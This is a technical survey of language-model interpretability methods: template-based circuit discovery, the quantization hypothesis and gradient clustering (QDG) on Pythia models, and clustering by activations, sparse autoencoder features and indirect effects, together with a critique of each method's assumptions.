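# Discovering language model behaviors by clustering ordinary text before circuit analysis

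## Circuits, prompt templates and ordinary text

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It reads the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations inside the network produce those probabilities. They have mostly begun by choosing a task, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and then searched the network for the parts responsible. Since 2023, a smaller line of work has started from ordinary text instead. Researchers use an algorithm to group predictions that a model seems to make in the same way, and only then look for the parts responsible.

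Any token in a document can serve as a test of a language model. The text before it is the context, and the token itself is the answer token. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call the two together a sample. The usual score for a sample is the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave the answer token. The loss is 0 when p is 100%, 0.69 when p is 50%, and 4.6 when p is 1%. Michaud and colleagues clustered only samples with a loss below 0.1 nats, which corresponds to p above about 90%. This cutoff is sensible because it is hard to study how a model does something it mostly fails to do.

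A behavior is a recurring kind of next-token prediction, such as continuing a numbered list. A mechanism is the internal computation that produces a prediction. Several mechanisms may produce the same behavior, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from confusing behaviors with mechanisms.

### The usual workflow

The models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, from which later components take their input. One can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component uses another's output. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for a behavior.

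*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers usually find a circuit. They pick a behavior, build a dataset that elicits it and choose a metric. They then decide how finely to divide the network, and repeatedly intervene on its parts, discarding those that don't matter to the behavior.

The standard example is indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should predict "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. It used templated prompts, made by filling the slots in 15 sentence patterns with random names, places and objects. Its metric was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, where a logit is the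 raw score the model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

To find which heads produce the answer, researchers need a second prompt for comparison. One option is a counterfactual prompt, which is minimally changed so that the correct answer differs. For example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the correct answer "John". Wang and colleagues instead put three unrelated names into the same sentence, which keeps the grammar but leaves no obvious recipient.

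The next step is ablation, which means overwriting a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) and measuring how the metric changes. The result depends on the replacement value. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it, perhaps because later components depend on the activation's usual average value. Using the average over a set of prompts avoids that problem, but it erases only the information that varies between the prompts. If every prompt in the set repeats a name, the average still carries the information that some name occurs twice, which is why Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name prompts. Another option is to copy in the component's activation from a counterfactual prompt. Conmy and colleagues prefer this, citing an earlier argument that zeros and averages take the network too far from any state it could reach.

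The last step is to keep the parts with the largest effects. Automated methods rank all edges by score and keep the smallest top-ranked set that preserves enough of the model's performance, generally 80% or more on separate test prompts (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026, *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*). Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output by hand and found 26 heads, which together detect the name that occurs twice, suppress it, and copy the remaining name to the output.

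### Indirect effect and faithfulness

The score in that ranking is usually some version of the indirect effect. Write m for the metric, x for the prompt, a for a component's activation on x, and a′ for its activation on the counterfactual prompt. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the indirect effect as the change in the metric when one swaps a for a′ and leaves the rest of the network to run as normal:

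IE = m(x with a set to a′) − m(x)

Computing this exactly takes another run of the model for every component, which is the inefficiency that *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) set out to remove. The cost adds up quickly: Rai and colleagues count around ten thousand edges in GPT-2 small and around a million in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The shortcut is a first-order approximation:

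IE ≈ ∇ₐm · (a′ − a)

Here ∇ₐm is the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with the activation, and the bracket is how far the activation would move. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. The estimate is a linear approximation, so it works where the metric is roughly linear between a and a′. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most of the network they studied but too low in the earliest layers, and they switched to a version that needs more compute because it takes the gradient at ten points between a and a′. Where they had no counterfactual prompt, they set a′ to zero, and the simple estimate becomes −∇ₐm · a.

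Faithfulness is the test of the finished circuit. It is the share of the model's performance that remains when one ablates everything outside the circuit:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.6, the fully ablated model 0.6, and the circuit 3.0, the faithfulness is (3.0 − 0.6) / (3.6 − 0.6) = 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so it is not quite a percentage. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that reduce the model's preference for the correct name, and a circuit without such heads can have a larger logit difference than the full model. They report that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, but they calculate this as 3.10 / 3.56, without subtracting a baseline, so it is not comparable with scores from the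 formula above.

### Features, induction and clustering

Attention heads and single neurons make awkward nodes, because one of them often plays several unrelated roles. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here x is the activation. Each direction vᵢ is a feature, the coefficient fᵢ is its strength on the current input, b is a fixed offset and ε is the error, the part of x that the sum doesn't capture. The training objective favors accurate reconstruction and penalizes large coefficients, so most of the fᵢ are zero. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, and the errors still accounted for 1–15% of the variance. They keep the errors in the circuit as separate nodes. This accounts for what the features miss, but it means that part of a circuit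 may consist of nodes that nobody can interpret.

Induction is predicting the next token by copying what followed the same text earlier in the context. Conmy and colleagues give the example "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which should continue with "ley". In the textbook mechanism, one attention head marks each position with the token just before it. A second head finds a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position. The copied token can be anything, so sorting samples by what the model predicts would scatter induction over the whole vocabulary.

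Sorting samples by how the model predicts requires a vector for each sample and a clustering algorithm. K-means, the simplest, places k centers among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It works best when groups are compact and roughly round. Spectral clustering treats the samples as a network in which more similar samples have stronger links. It uses the leading eigenvectors of a matrix derived from that network as new coordinates, which place strongly linked samples close together, and then splits the samples with an ordinary method such as k-means. This can recover irregularly shaped groups. In both methods, the researcher normally chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm returns that many whether or not the data contain that many distinct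 groups.

### Why start from text

The simplest argument against templates is that they cover only behaviors someone has already thought of. Marks and colleagues complain that methods that need curated data force researchers to "begin with the answer". In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) similarly object that activation patching (ablation with counterfactual values) applies only to the few predictions for which someone has built a template and a contrast.

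Ferrando and Voita also show that results can depend heavily on the choice of counterfactual prompt. In one well-known task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, and the original study used a starting year ending in "01" as the counterfactual. They found that the important heads were mostly the same for both prompts. This makes sense because "00" is still a wrong answer after "01", so the model still has to compare numbers. When the counterfactual used "00" instead, the heads that earlier work had tied to the comparison became less important.

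The other argument is that a template may hold fixed the variation that would reveal another mechanism. Wang and colleagues found a small case of this in their own task. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the apple (milk in their version) is handed over, so that both names occurred twice, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Some heads in the circuit also attended to the extra "Mary", a pattern that the templates had never produced and the analysis did not cover. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme case in subject–verb agreement, the choice between forms such as "is" and "are". In GPT-2 small, the templates for this one task fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group shared almost nothing with those from the other. Rai and colleagues also find signs of several mechanisms within single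 tasks.

Circuits can differ in structure and still do the same thing, which calls for some caution here. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept a copying task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models (an open family of language models in many sizes). The circuits differed in structure, but edges specific to one frequency band also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) supports templates more directly. It reports an agreement circuit that carries over to other templates and to naturalistic sentences, and that survives most small changes to its original template, though not an adverb before the verb. Whether a template hides mechanisms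 therefore probably depends on the task. The coverage argument does not depend on these results, and it looks stronger than the argument that templates hide mechanisms.

### What ordinary text lacks

Templates are popular partly because, in a strict template, each token position plays the same role in every prompt, so a researcher can average a component's effect at that position over the whole dataset. Ordinary samples aren't aligned this way, so Marks and colleagues sum effects over all positions before averaging over samples. Summing loses information, because a component that raises the metric at one position and lowers it at another can come out near zero, and one with small effects everywhere can outrank one with a single large effect. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured the cancellation on indirect object identification in GPT-2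 small. Among the top 1% of edges, 17.1% changed depending on whether opposite signs could cancel, compared with 3.9% between different subsets of the data. To address this, they use a language model to label spans of text by role, such as "subject", and then align those spans. This helps with sentences of different lengths, but the examples must still share a rough outline, and samples from a cluster may not.

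Ordinary text also usually lacks an obvious counterfactual. The wrong answer is clear for the sentence about Mary and John, but usually not for a random line of code or a clause from a contract, so the researcher has to fall back on zero ablation and the bare probability of the answer token. Current tools still reflect the preference for contrasts. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit discovery, has users map their own data onto prompt templates, with corrupted counterparts for the algorithms that need them. It leaves an instruction-following benchmark out of discovery because that benchmark has no natural contrasting pair. More generally, Conmy and colleagues argue that a clearly defined behavior should give a circuit that is easier to interpret than the mix of circuits behind a vague one.

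The alternative is a two-step pipeline, which Marks and colleagues ran from raw text to thousands of circuits. The first step represents each sample by a vector taken from the model's internals and clusters the vectors. The second step treats each cluster as a dataset and finds its circuit. Michaud and colleagues, who proposed the clustering, hoped that the clusters would correspond to "quanta", indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill. The pipeline can be useful without that strong hypothesis, but two more modest questions need answers. The first is whether the clusters are real behaviors or reflect the clustering algorithm and the coincidence of a common answer token. The second is whether their circuits are clean, meaning small, faithful and limited to one mechanism. Marks and colleagues call evaluating both clusters and circuits an important open problem.

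## Grouping text by gradients in a small Pythia model (2023)

Michaud and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why the average loss of language models falls smoothly as the models grow, even though particular abilities sometimes seem to appear all at once. Their explanation holds only if a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces. They devised the clustering method to look for those pieces in a real model, not mainly to find datasets for circuit analysis.

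### The quantization hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues suppose that predicting text takes a large but countable set of these pieces, the quanta, and that a model has either learned a given one or hasn't. Some help with many tokens and others with very few, so a well-trained model should learn the most useful ones first, and a larger model should get further down the list. The hypothesis also assumes that frequency of use follows a power law. The k-th quantum on the list helps with a randomly chosen token with probability

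p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If learning a quantum always lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that use it, the avoidable loss that remains after n quanta is proportional to the sum of p_k over all the quanta still missing. This sum shrinks as n^−α. If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls as the same power of model size. A smooth curve can therefore be the average of a very large number of small jumps.

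Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task, multitask sparse parity, in which this happens. Each input is a string of bits. Some of the bits indicate which of 500 subtasks applies, and the network must work out whether three particular bits among another 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. Each subtask has its own three bits, and subtask frequencies follow a power law, so some come up much more often than others. The loss on each subtask stays flat for a while and then drops. The drops come at different times, roughly from the most frequent subtask to the least, so the average loss declines smoothly. The explanation can therefore work for data with the right structure, but Michaud and colleagues built that structure into the task. They used clustering to try to find out whether ordinary text has it too.

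### One skill per token or several

Michaud and colleagues classify samples as monogenic or polygenic, terms that in genetics describe traits that depend on one gene or on many. A sample is monogenic if a single quantum determines how well the model predicts its answer token, and polygenic if several quanta each improve the prediction a little. On a monogenic sample, the loss should drop abruptly at the model size where the relevant quantum first appears. On a polygenic sample, it should fall in several steps, or so gradually that no step stands out.

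To see which kind is more common, they measured the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings (the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back). Some tokens showed a single sharp drop in loss, but more often the loss improved at several model sizes, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic.

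This is awkward for clustering, because the algorithm puts each sample in exactly one group. Suppose the text is "Berlin, Germany; Madrid, Spain; Paris," and the answer token is "France". The model may use the fact that Paris is in France, and it may also use the pattern of the list, in which a country follows each city. The sample could reasonably be grouped with other mentions of France or with other lists of cities and countries, but either choice would miss the other similarity. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that clustering the tokens involves "the likely unrealistic assumption" that they are monogenic.

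The evidence from the loss curves is also weaker than it may look. Using either term means assuming the hypothesis is true. If a sharp drop counts as one quantum and gradual improvement counts as many, nearly any curve is compatible with the hypothesis. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise. Michaud and colleagues point out that several training runs at each size, with different random seeds, would better test whether a drop is real. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and concede that treating scaling as a smooth process might be simpler than supposing that most tokens depend on many hidden quanta.

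### From gradients to clusters

The method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, whereas attribution patching uses gradients with respect to activations. For each sample, the gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the rate at which the loss on that sample would change as that weight changed.

The idea is that if the model uses a module to predict a token, the weights in that module will tend to have nonzero gradients, while weights in irrelevant modules will have gradients near zero. Two samples that rely on the same module should therefore have similar gradients. Michaud and colleagues call gradient similarity a crude proxy for whether the model uses similar mechanisms on the two samples.

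They applied it to the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million non-embedding parameters, in these steps:

1. Select 10,000 tokens from the Pile test set that the model predicts with a loss below 0.1 nats. Skip any token that the model could get by copying from earlier in the context, using a simple filter for repeated three-token sequences.
2. For each sample, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the attention and MLP layers, and join all the numbers into one vector.
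3. Divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction matters.
4. Take the dot product of every pair of vectors. As all the vectors now have length 1, this is their cosine similarity c, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.
5. Convert each cosine to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π.
6. Run spectral clustering on the table of angular similarities and ask for 400 clusters, with k-means making the final assignments.

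Step 2 leaves out the embedding and unembedding matrices, which turn tokens into vectors at the input and turn the last vector into logits at the output. These matrices have very many parameters, and Michaud and colleagues suspected that their gradients would reflect the input and output tokens more than the computation in between. Step 2 also leaves out the layer-norm parameters, which rescale activations between layers, because their gradients seemed to contain less information about the clusters in toy experiments.

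The normalization in step 3 matters because the size of a gradient depends heavily on how confident the model already is. All else being equal, a token predicted at 99% gives a much smaller gradient than one predicted at 91%, even if the mechanism is the same. The drawback is that when the model is almost certain, the direction of the gradient depends on a very small remaining error, and normalization gives that error as much weight as a larger one.

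Angular similarity runs from 0 to 1, which suits spectral clustering because link strengths between samples shouldn't be negative. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and an angular similarity of 0.67. Perpendicular gradients have a similarity of 0.5, so two samples with nothing in common still have a fairly strong link, and a group stands out only because its members' similarities to each other are higher than the background of about 0.5. A uniform background would do little harm, since spectral clustering can absorb it into a single eigenvector. But the differences that define the groups may be small, so noise in the gradients can easily blur them.

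QDG also requires a lot of computation. With 10,000 samples, the gradient vectors contain about 190 billion numbers and form about 50 million pairs to compare. Computing the similarities took a few hours on one A100 data-center GPU. Michaud and colleagues describe the method as "neither very principled nor scalable". A later, larger run reduced the computation by first projecting the gradients to fewer dimensions.

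### What the filters leave out

Michaud and colleagues set the loss cutoff partly to select predictions that the model gets right and partly because they suspected that tokens with very low loss are more often monogenic. Losses close to zero are by far the most common in all the Pythia models they measured.

However, these tokens, with losses below 0.1 nats (0.14 bits), contribute very little to the average loss. Most of it comes from tokens with losses of 5–10 bits, where the model gave the answer token a probability between about 3% and 0.1%. QDG therefore clusters tokens on which the model has almost nothing left to learn, while the hypothesis it is meant to support is about how models reduce their loss on all the others.

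The cutoff also excludes samples where the model is right to be uncertain. If ten words are equally likely to come next, the best possible model gives each a probability of 10% and has a loss of 2.3 nats whichever one appears. Narrowing the whole vocabulary down to those ten words may take a good deal of grammar and world knowledge, but the sample would still be left out of the clustering. The filter only keeps text where one continuation is close to certain, such as the end of a long word or a fixed phrase.

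The copying filter removes a sample if the answer token and the two tokens before it have already occurred, in that order, earlier in the context. For example, if each word is one token and a document mentions "the blue whale" and later reaches "the blue", the filter removes the sample whose answer is "whale". If the earlier mention was "a blue whale", the filter keeps the sample, although the model could copy the answer just as well. The filter also removes samples that don't require copying. When a document uses "in order to" twice, the filter removes the second "to", which a model could easily predict from "in order" alone. Michaud and colleagues say that the filter isn't very comprehensive.

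They gave two reasons for filtering out induction samples. Induction is so common that it might have crowded out other behaviors, and early experiments suggested that QDG had trouble grouping induction samples together. The second reason raises doubt about whether gradients group text by mechanism, because induction has a well-understood mechanism and ought to be an easy case. Removing induction made the remaining clusters more varied, but it also removed a known case that could have been used to check them.

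The sample size also limits which behaviors can appear. With 10,000 samples and 400 clusters, the average cluster has 25 members. A behavior that accounts for one in 10,000 eligible tokens would contribute about one sample, too few to form a recognizable group. The clusters are therefore examples of a very small model's common, confident predictions, most of which don't involve copying. They can suggest behaviors that nobody had thought to study, but they can't show what share of the model's behavior researchers have found.

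### The clusters

Many of the clusters, though not all, seemed to reflect a coherent behavior. Michaud and colleagues judged this by reading the clusters, and reported no count of coherent ones or coherence score. This makes the claim hard to compare with results from other methods, because people are good at finding a common thread in a list of examples after the fact.

Most of the clusters involve a single answer token. Michaud and colleagues inspected them and found that the samples in a cluster usually also shared a coherent reason for that token. One of their example clusters contains line breaks in text with a limited line length. The behavior is more specific than predicting a line break, because the model has to detect that the current line is nearly full. Line breaks after a heading or at the end of a paragraph would presumably require a different behavior.

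The samples in the other illustrated cluster continue numerical sequences, and their answer tokens are different numbers. This cluster is the best evidence in the paper that QDG can find a rule that isn't tied to a particular output. Researchers later looked for a circuit behind it, as they did for some other clusters.

Michaud and colleagues also ran QDG on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple stories. They again used 10,000 samples and 400 clusters, but with a looser cutoff of 1 bit, which lets in any token the model gave a probability above 50%. Many clusters were simple patterns from the dataset. One contained "time" after "Once upon a", which opens many of the stories. Another contained commas after opening phrases such as "A few moments later" and "Soon", and a third contained the quotation mark that begins a character's speech.

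They considered another TinyStories cluster more interesting. In it, the model predicts a noun that the story has already mentioned, so the answers again vary and include "door", "wagon" and "letter". This is close to copying, but the words just before the noun can differ from those before its earlier mention. In one sample, a mother reads "the letter" to her children and they later thank her "for the letter". A filter for repeated three-token sequences would not remove this sample. The model might be using induction or keeping track of which objects are in the story, and we can't tell which from the cluster alone. Michaud and colleagues say that the clusters provide examples of skills for further study but don't explain how the model carries them out.

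### Sorting by the answer token instead

Since the samples in most QDG clusters share an answer token, the natural comparison is to sort the 10,000 samples by that token without using gradients. This takes almost no computation and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

Such a sorting would combine predictions that the model makes for different reasons, such as "time" in "Once upon a time" and "time" in "for the first time". It would also separate predictions that the model makes for the same reason, such as the next number in different sequences. QDG is worth the extra effort to the extent that it avoids these mistakes. The clusters of number sequences and story nouns are evidence that it sometimes groups predictions made for the same reason. The cluster of line breaks in text of limited width suggests that it can also separate predictions made for different reasons, although confirming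 this would require checking that line breaks with other causes ended up in other clusters.

A slightly better version would sort samples by the answer token and the two or three tokens before it. This would recover "Once upon a time" perfectly, and probably many of the other clusters based on fixed phrases. It would do badly on number sequences and on commas after varied opening phrases. Michaud and colleagues reported neither comparison, so it is unclear from their results how many of the 400 clusters required gradients.

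There is also a mathematical reason to expect gradients to favor shared answer tokens. The derivation is not in Michaud and colleagues' paper, but it requires only the chain rule. Consider one weight matrix W at one token position. It receives an activation a and outputs z = Wa. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z, which is the error signal that reaches this matrix from the output. The gradient with respect to the weights is then

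∂L/∂W = δaᵀ

This is an outer product, a table in which the entry in row i and column j is δᵢ times aⱼ. To take the dot product of the gradients of two samples, one multiplies their tables entry by entry and adds everything up, and the sum factors:

⟨δ₁a₁ᵀ, δ₂a₂ᵀ⟩ = (δ₁ · δ₂)(a₁ · a₂)

Dividing by the lengths gives

cosine of the gradients = cos(δ₁, δ₂) × cos(a₁, a₂)

So the similarity of two gradients is the similarity of their errors multiplied by the similarity of their activations. If either similarity is near zero, the gradients look unrelated, even when the other is high.

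The error depends directly on the answer token. At the logits, the error for each token in the vocabulary is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if the token is the answer. Suppose in one context the model gives "time" a probability of 0.95 and "day" 0.05, and "time" is correct. The errors are −0.05 for "time" and +0.05 for "day". In an unrelated context, the model gives "time" 0.92 and "night" 0.08, and "time" is again correct, so the errors are −0.08 and +0.08. The cosine of the two error vectors is 0.5, entirely because of the shared answer. In a third context, the model gives "dog" 0.95 and "cat" 0.05, and "dog" is correct. Its error vector has no tokens in common with the first, so their cosine is 0.

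Treating these cosines as if they applied at the weight matrix, we can multiply each by the similarity of the activations to get the cosine of the gradients. If the two "time" contexts are fairly different, with an activation similarity of 0.4, the cosine of their gradients is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the model handles the "dog" context in much the same way as the first "time" context, with an activation similarity of 0.9, the cosine is still 0 × 0.9 = 0. As angular similarities, these are 0.56 and 0.50. The clustering would be more likely to group the two samples with the same answer, although the other pair has much more similar activations.

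Leaving out the gradients of the unembedding matrix doesn't prevent this, because the error still passes back through that matrix to the attention and MLP weights, carrying information about the answer token. The effect should be strongest in the last layers, which are closest to the output.

The numbers in the example are simplified, and the product rule is exact only for one matrix at one position. In a transformer, earlier positions also influence the prediction through attention, so a sample's gradient is a sum of outer products over the whole context. The full comparison adds up the dot products for all the matrices, and matrices with larger gradients count for more. At earlier positions and in lower layers, the error signal depends on how later components use that position, which may have more to do with the mechanism than with the answer. Related tokens can also have similar vectors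 in the unembedding matrix, which would make their errors similar. This could help explain the cluster of number sequences, but it can't be the whole explanation if the model's second choice is often a neighboring number. If the answer is 7 and the second choice is 8 in one sample, and the reverse is true in another, the errors point in exactly opposite directions.

The derivation plausibly explains the trouble with induction that Michaud and colleagues saw in their early experiments, though they didn't test this explanation. Two induction samples usually have different answers, and therefore dissimilar errors at the output, even if the same attention heads do the copying.

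### Cluster sizes and the power law

If the hypothesis is right and each cluster corresponds to one quantum, a cluster's size should reflect how often the model uses that quantum, so the sizes should follow the same power law as the frequencies. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 from the average losses of six Pythia models, excluding the largest model because it didn't fit the trend. A log-log plot of cluster size against rank should then have a slope of −(α + 1), or about −1.08. With that slope, the cluster at rank 100 would be about 12 times as large as the one at rank 1,000.

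The cluster sizes depend on the number of clusters chosen, and no number is obviously right. Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with many different numbers, plotted the resulting curves together, and measured the slope of their outer edge, or envelope. Between ranks 100 and 1,000 the slope was about −1.24, so size fell 17-fold over that range instead of 12-fold. Clusters at these ranks are small, since dividing 10,000 samples into 1,000 groups leaves an average of only ten per group.

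To test how far off such an estimate might be, Michaud and colleagues simulated the procedure with made-up gradients. They created 1,000 subtasks whose sizes followed a known power law, drew random vectors around a center for each subtask, and applied spectral clustering. With many dimensions and a lot of noise, the simulated curves resembled those from the language model. When they varied the true exponent between 0.8 and 1.5, the slope of the envelope rose and fell with it, but with errors of around 0.2. They therefore put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, which is larger than the 0.16 gap between −1.24 and −1.08.

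Multitask sparse parity allowed a more realistic check, because the gradients come from a trained network and the correct groups are known. Michaud and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on 500 subtasks, took 10,000 samples that it solved with almost no loss, and ran QDG on the gradients for all the parameters. The subtask frequencies had a built-in slope of −1.4, but the slope estimated from the clusters was about −1.1.

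In this test, samples from the same subtask had more similar gradients, on average, than samples from different subtasks. The answer can't explain this, because every subtask has both odd and even cases. The input might explain part of it, because it contains a bit that identifies the subtask, and the gradients of the first layer depend directly on the input. Still, this result is stronger evidence that gradients contain information about mechanisms than the Pythia clusters are, because the answer token and the mechanism are hard to separate in those clusters.

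This result is discouraging for the power law. The error of 0.3 is larger than the gap that Michaud and colleagues were trying to interpret. On sparse parity, the slope from the clusters was shallower than the true one. If QDG had the same bias on the language model, the true slope would be around −1.5, much further from the predicted −1.08. The bias may not carry over, but the possibility means the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

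The slope could also come from word frequencies rather than quanta. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, giving a slope of about −1. If most clusters contain a single answer token, their sizes may follow a similar distribution. The loss and copying filters change which tokens remain, so the exact slope is hard to guess, but grouping the same 10,000 samples by answer token would have measured it. Michaud and colleagues say they are encouraged by a "very roughly" compatible result and call the measurement quite imprecise. That description is fair, and it makes the slope weak evidence that the clusters are quanta.

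### Skills that depend on other skills

The 2023 theory treats quanta as independent, so a model learns them in an order set only by how often they are used. Michaud and colleagues already suspected that this was too simple, and suggested that quanta might form a hierarchy in which some depend on others. Michaud has since co-authored two papers that explore this direction. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Domino effect" in which networks learn skills one after another, and some skills begin to improve just as others are complete. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses a synthetic task to study when one can train a specialized model from scratch. Where skills form a hierarchy, training on broad data can provide the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

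The most detailed revision, by other researchers, is *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026). It keeps discrete quanta but argues that two quantities determine when a network learns one. Demand, p, is the share of examples that need the quantum. Conditional complexity, κ, is how hard the quantum is to learn given what the network has already learned. The time needed to learn it is roughly proportional to κ/p. In the paper's example, learning to compute x⁸ directly may be hard even if every training example requires it, but it becomes much easier once the network can square a number and apply that operation repeatedly.

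They tested the idea on a version of sparse parity in which tasks can build on one another. When the tasks were independent and equally complex, the network mostly learned the more frequent ones earlier, as in the original theory. In another experiment, each of 32 tasks combined its own parity with one that all the tasks shared. The loss on one such task fell to a plateau when the network learned the task's own parity, and fell again when it learned the shared one. The loss on a polygenic sample should fall in steps like these, and here the two quanta responsible are known.

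For clustering, the most relevant result from Minniti and colleagues may be that the training data can change which computations a network reuses. In a two-level version of the task, they kept the functions the same and varied only how often composed tasks appeared in the training data relative to the simpler tasks they build on. When the two were nearly equally common, the network learned the simpler tasks first, which is consistent with building on them. When the composed tasks were five times as common, it learned most of them first, apparently by a more direct route. If this also happens in language models, knowing that one task logically contains another isn't enough to tell whether two predictions share a mechanism.

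Minniti and colleagues also look for quanta differently, without clustering gradients. They trained a transformer to convert numerals into English number names and recovered candidate quanta from checkpoints saved during training. Their model of the network allows one input to use several quanta, which avoids the assumption that Michaud and colleagues considered unrealistic. But naming numbers is a tiny task compared with predicting the Pile, and a person can write down its rules in advance.

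## Grouping text by activations, sparse features and causal effects (2024)

Marks and colleagues, including Michaud, needed clusters for the first step of their pipeline from raw text to circuits. They tried gradients again, along with four other kinds of vector: dense activations, sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature activations, and the estimated indirect effects of each. They used text from the Pile and the same small Pythia model, which they call Pythia-70M because it has about 70 million parameters, including embeddings.

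Their filters were slightly different. They kept samples with a loss below 0.1 nats in some experiments and below 0.3 in others. The looser cutoff includes any answer token to which the model gave a probability above about 74%. To exclude induction, they dropped a sample if its last context token and its answer token had occurred side by side earlier in the context. This filter removes more copying than the one Michaud and colleagues used, because only two tokens have to match instead of three. For example, it drops "whale" after "the blue" if "a blue whale" appears earlier in the document.

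The new filter also removes more samples unrelated to copying. Once a document has used "of the", the filter removes every later "the" that follows "of". In a long document, the remaining samples are therefore mostly word pairs that are new to that document. The filter still keeps samples from numbered lists. After "Step 1 … Step 2 … Step", the pair "Step 3" is new, although the model may well use the earlier items to predict it.

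### Activations and sparse features

Dense activations are the simplest choice. One runs the model on the context, records the residual stream, the attention outputs or the values inside the MLP blocks, and joins them across all layers into one vector. Pythia-70M has six layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, so the residual stream at one token position gives a vector of 3,072 numbers.

This vector doesn't depend on the answer token, because the model computes its activations from the context alone. That avoids only part of the problem with gradients, which are more similar when two samples share an answer. But the samples are all confident, correct predictions, so by the last layers the activations must already contain the information that selects the answer.

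The main drawback of activations is that they include everything the model represents about the context, whether or not it helps predict the next token. A passage about medicine will activate medical directions even when the next token is a closing bracket. Activations may also share a large common component. In a separate experiment with Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues took activations for 20 keywords, such as "nurse" and "grant", and found very high cosine similarities between all of them until they subtracted the average. They don't mention subtracting the average in their description of the clustering. Without that step, the differences between groups could be small compared with what all samples share.

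SAE features should help with this. The 19 autoencoders for Pythia-70M have 32,768 features each, so a vector of all their features would have about 620,000 entries per token position. Based on the averages that Marks and colleagues report, only about 1,900 of these would be nonzero at a typical token. Feature activations are never negative, so the cosine similarity between two samples can't be negative either, and it is zero when they have no active features in common. A researcher can also inspect the shared features to try to understand why two samples were grouped together.

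Sparse vectors have drawbacks too. They require autoencoders, each of which took about 2 billion tokens of text to train, and they leave out the autoencoder's error. When Marks and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer with its reconstruction from features, the model's average loss rose by 0.24 to 0.58 nats, depending on the layer. That average covers all tokens, not just those the model predicts confidently, but an increase of that size suggests that the omitted error matters for prediction. Sparse features also don't solve the problem of topic, because a feature for medical text is active in medical text whatever the next token is.

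### Indirect effects

For the indirect effects, Marks and colleagues used the loss on the answer token as the metric and the linear estimate for zero ablation. For component i, with activation aᵢ, this is

effectᵢ = −gᵢaᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to aᵢ. A positive effect means that removing the component would raise the loss, so the component helps. If a component is active but has no influence on the answer, gᵢ is zero and it drops out of the vector.

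Zero is a more natural replacement value for SAE features than for dense activations. Most features are zero most of the time, so setting one to zero resembles a context where it is absent. For a neuron or a coordinate of the residual stream, zero may be far from any usual value. The formula also gives an inactive feature an effect of exactly zero, so the vector can't reflect a prediction that depends on something being absent.

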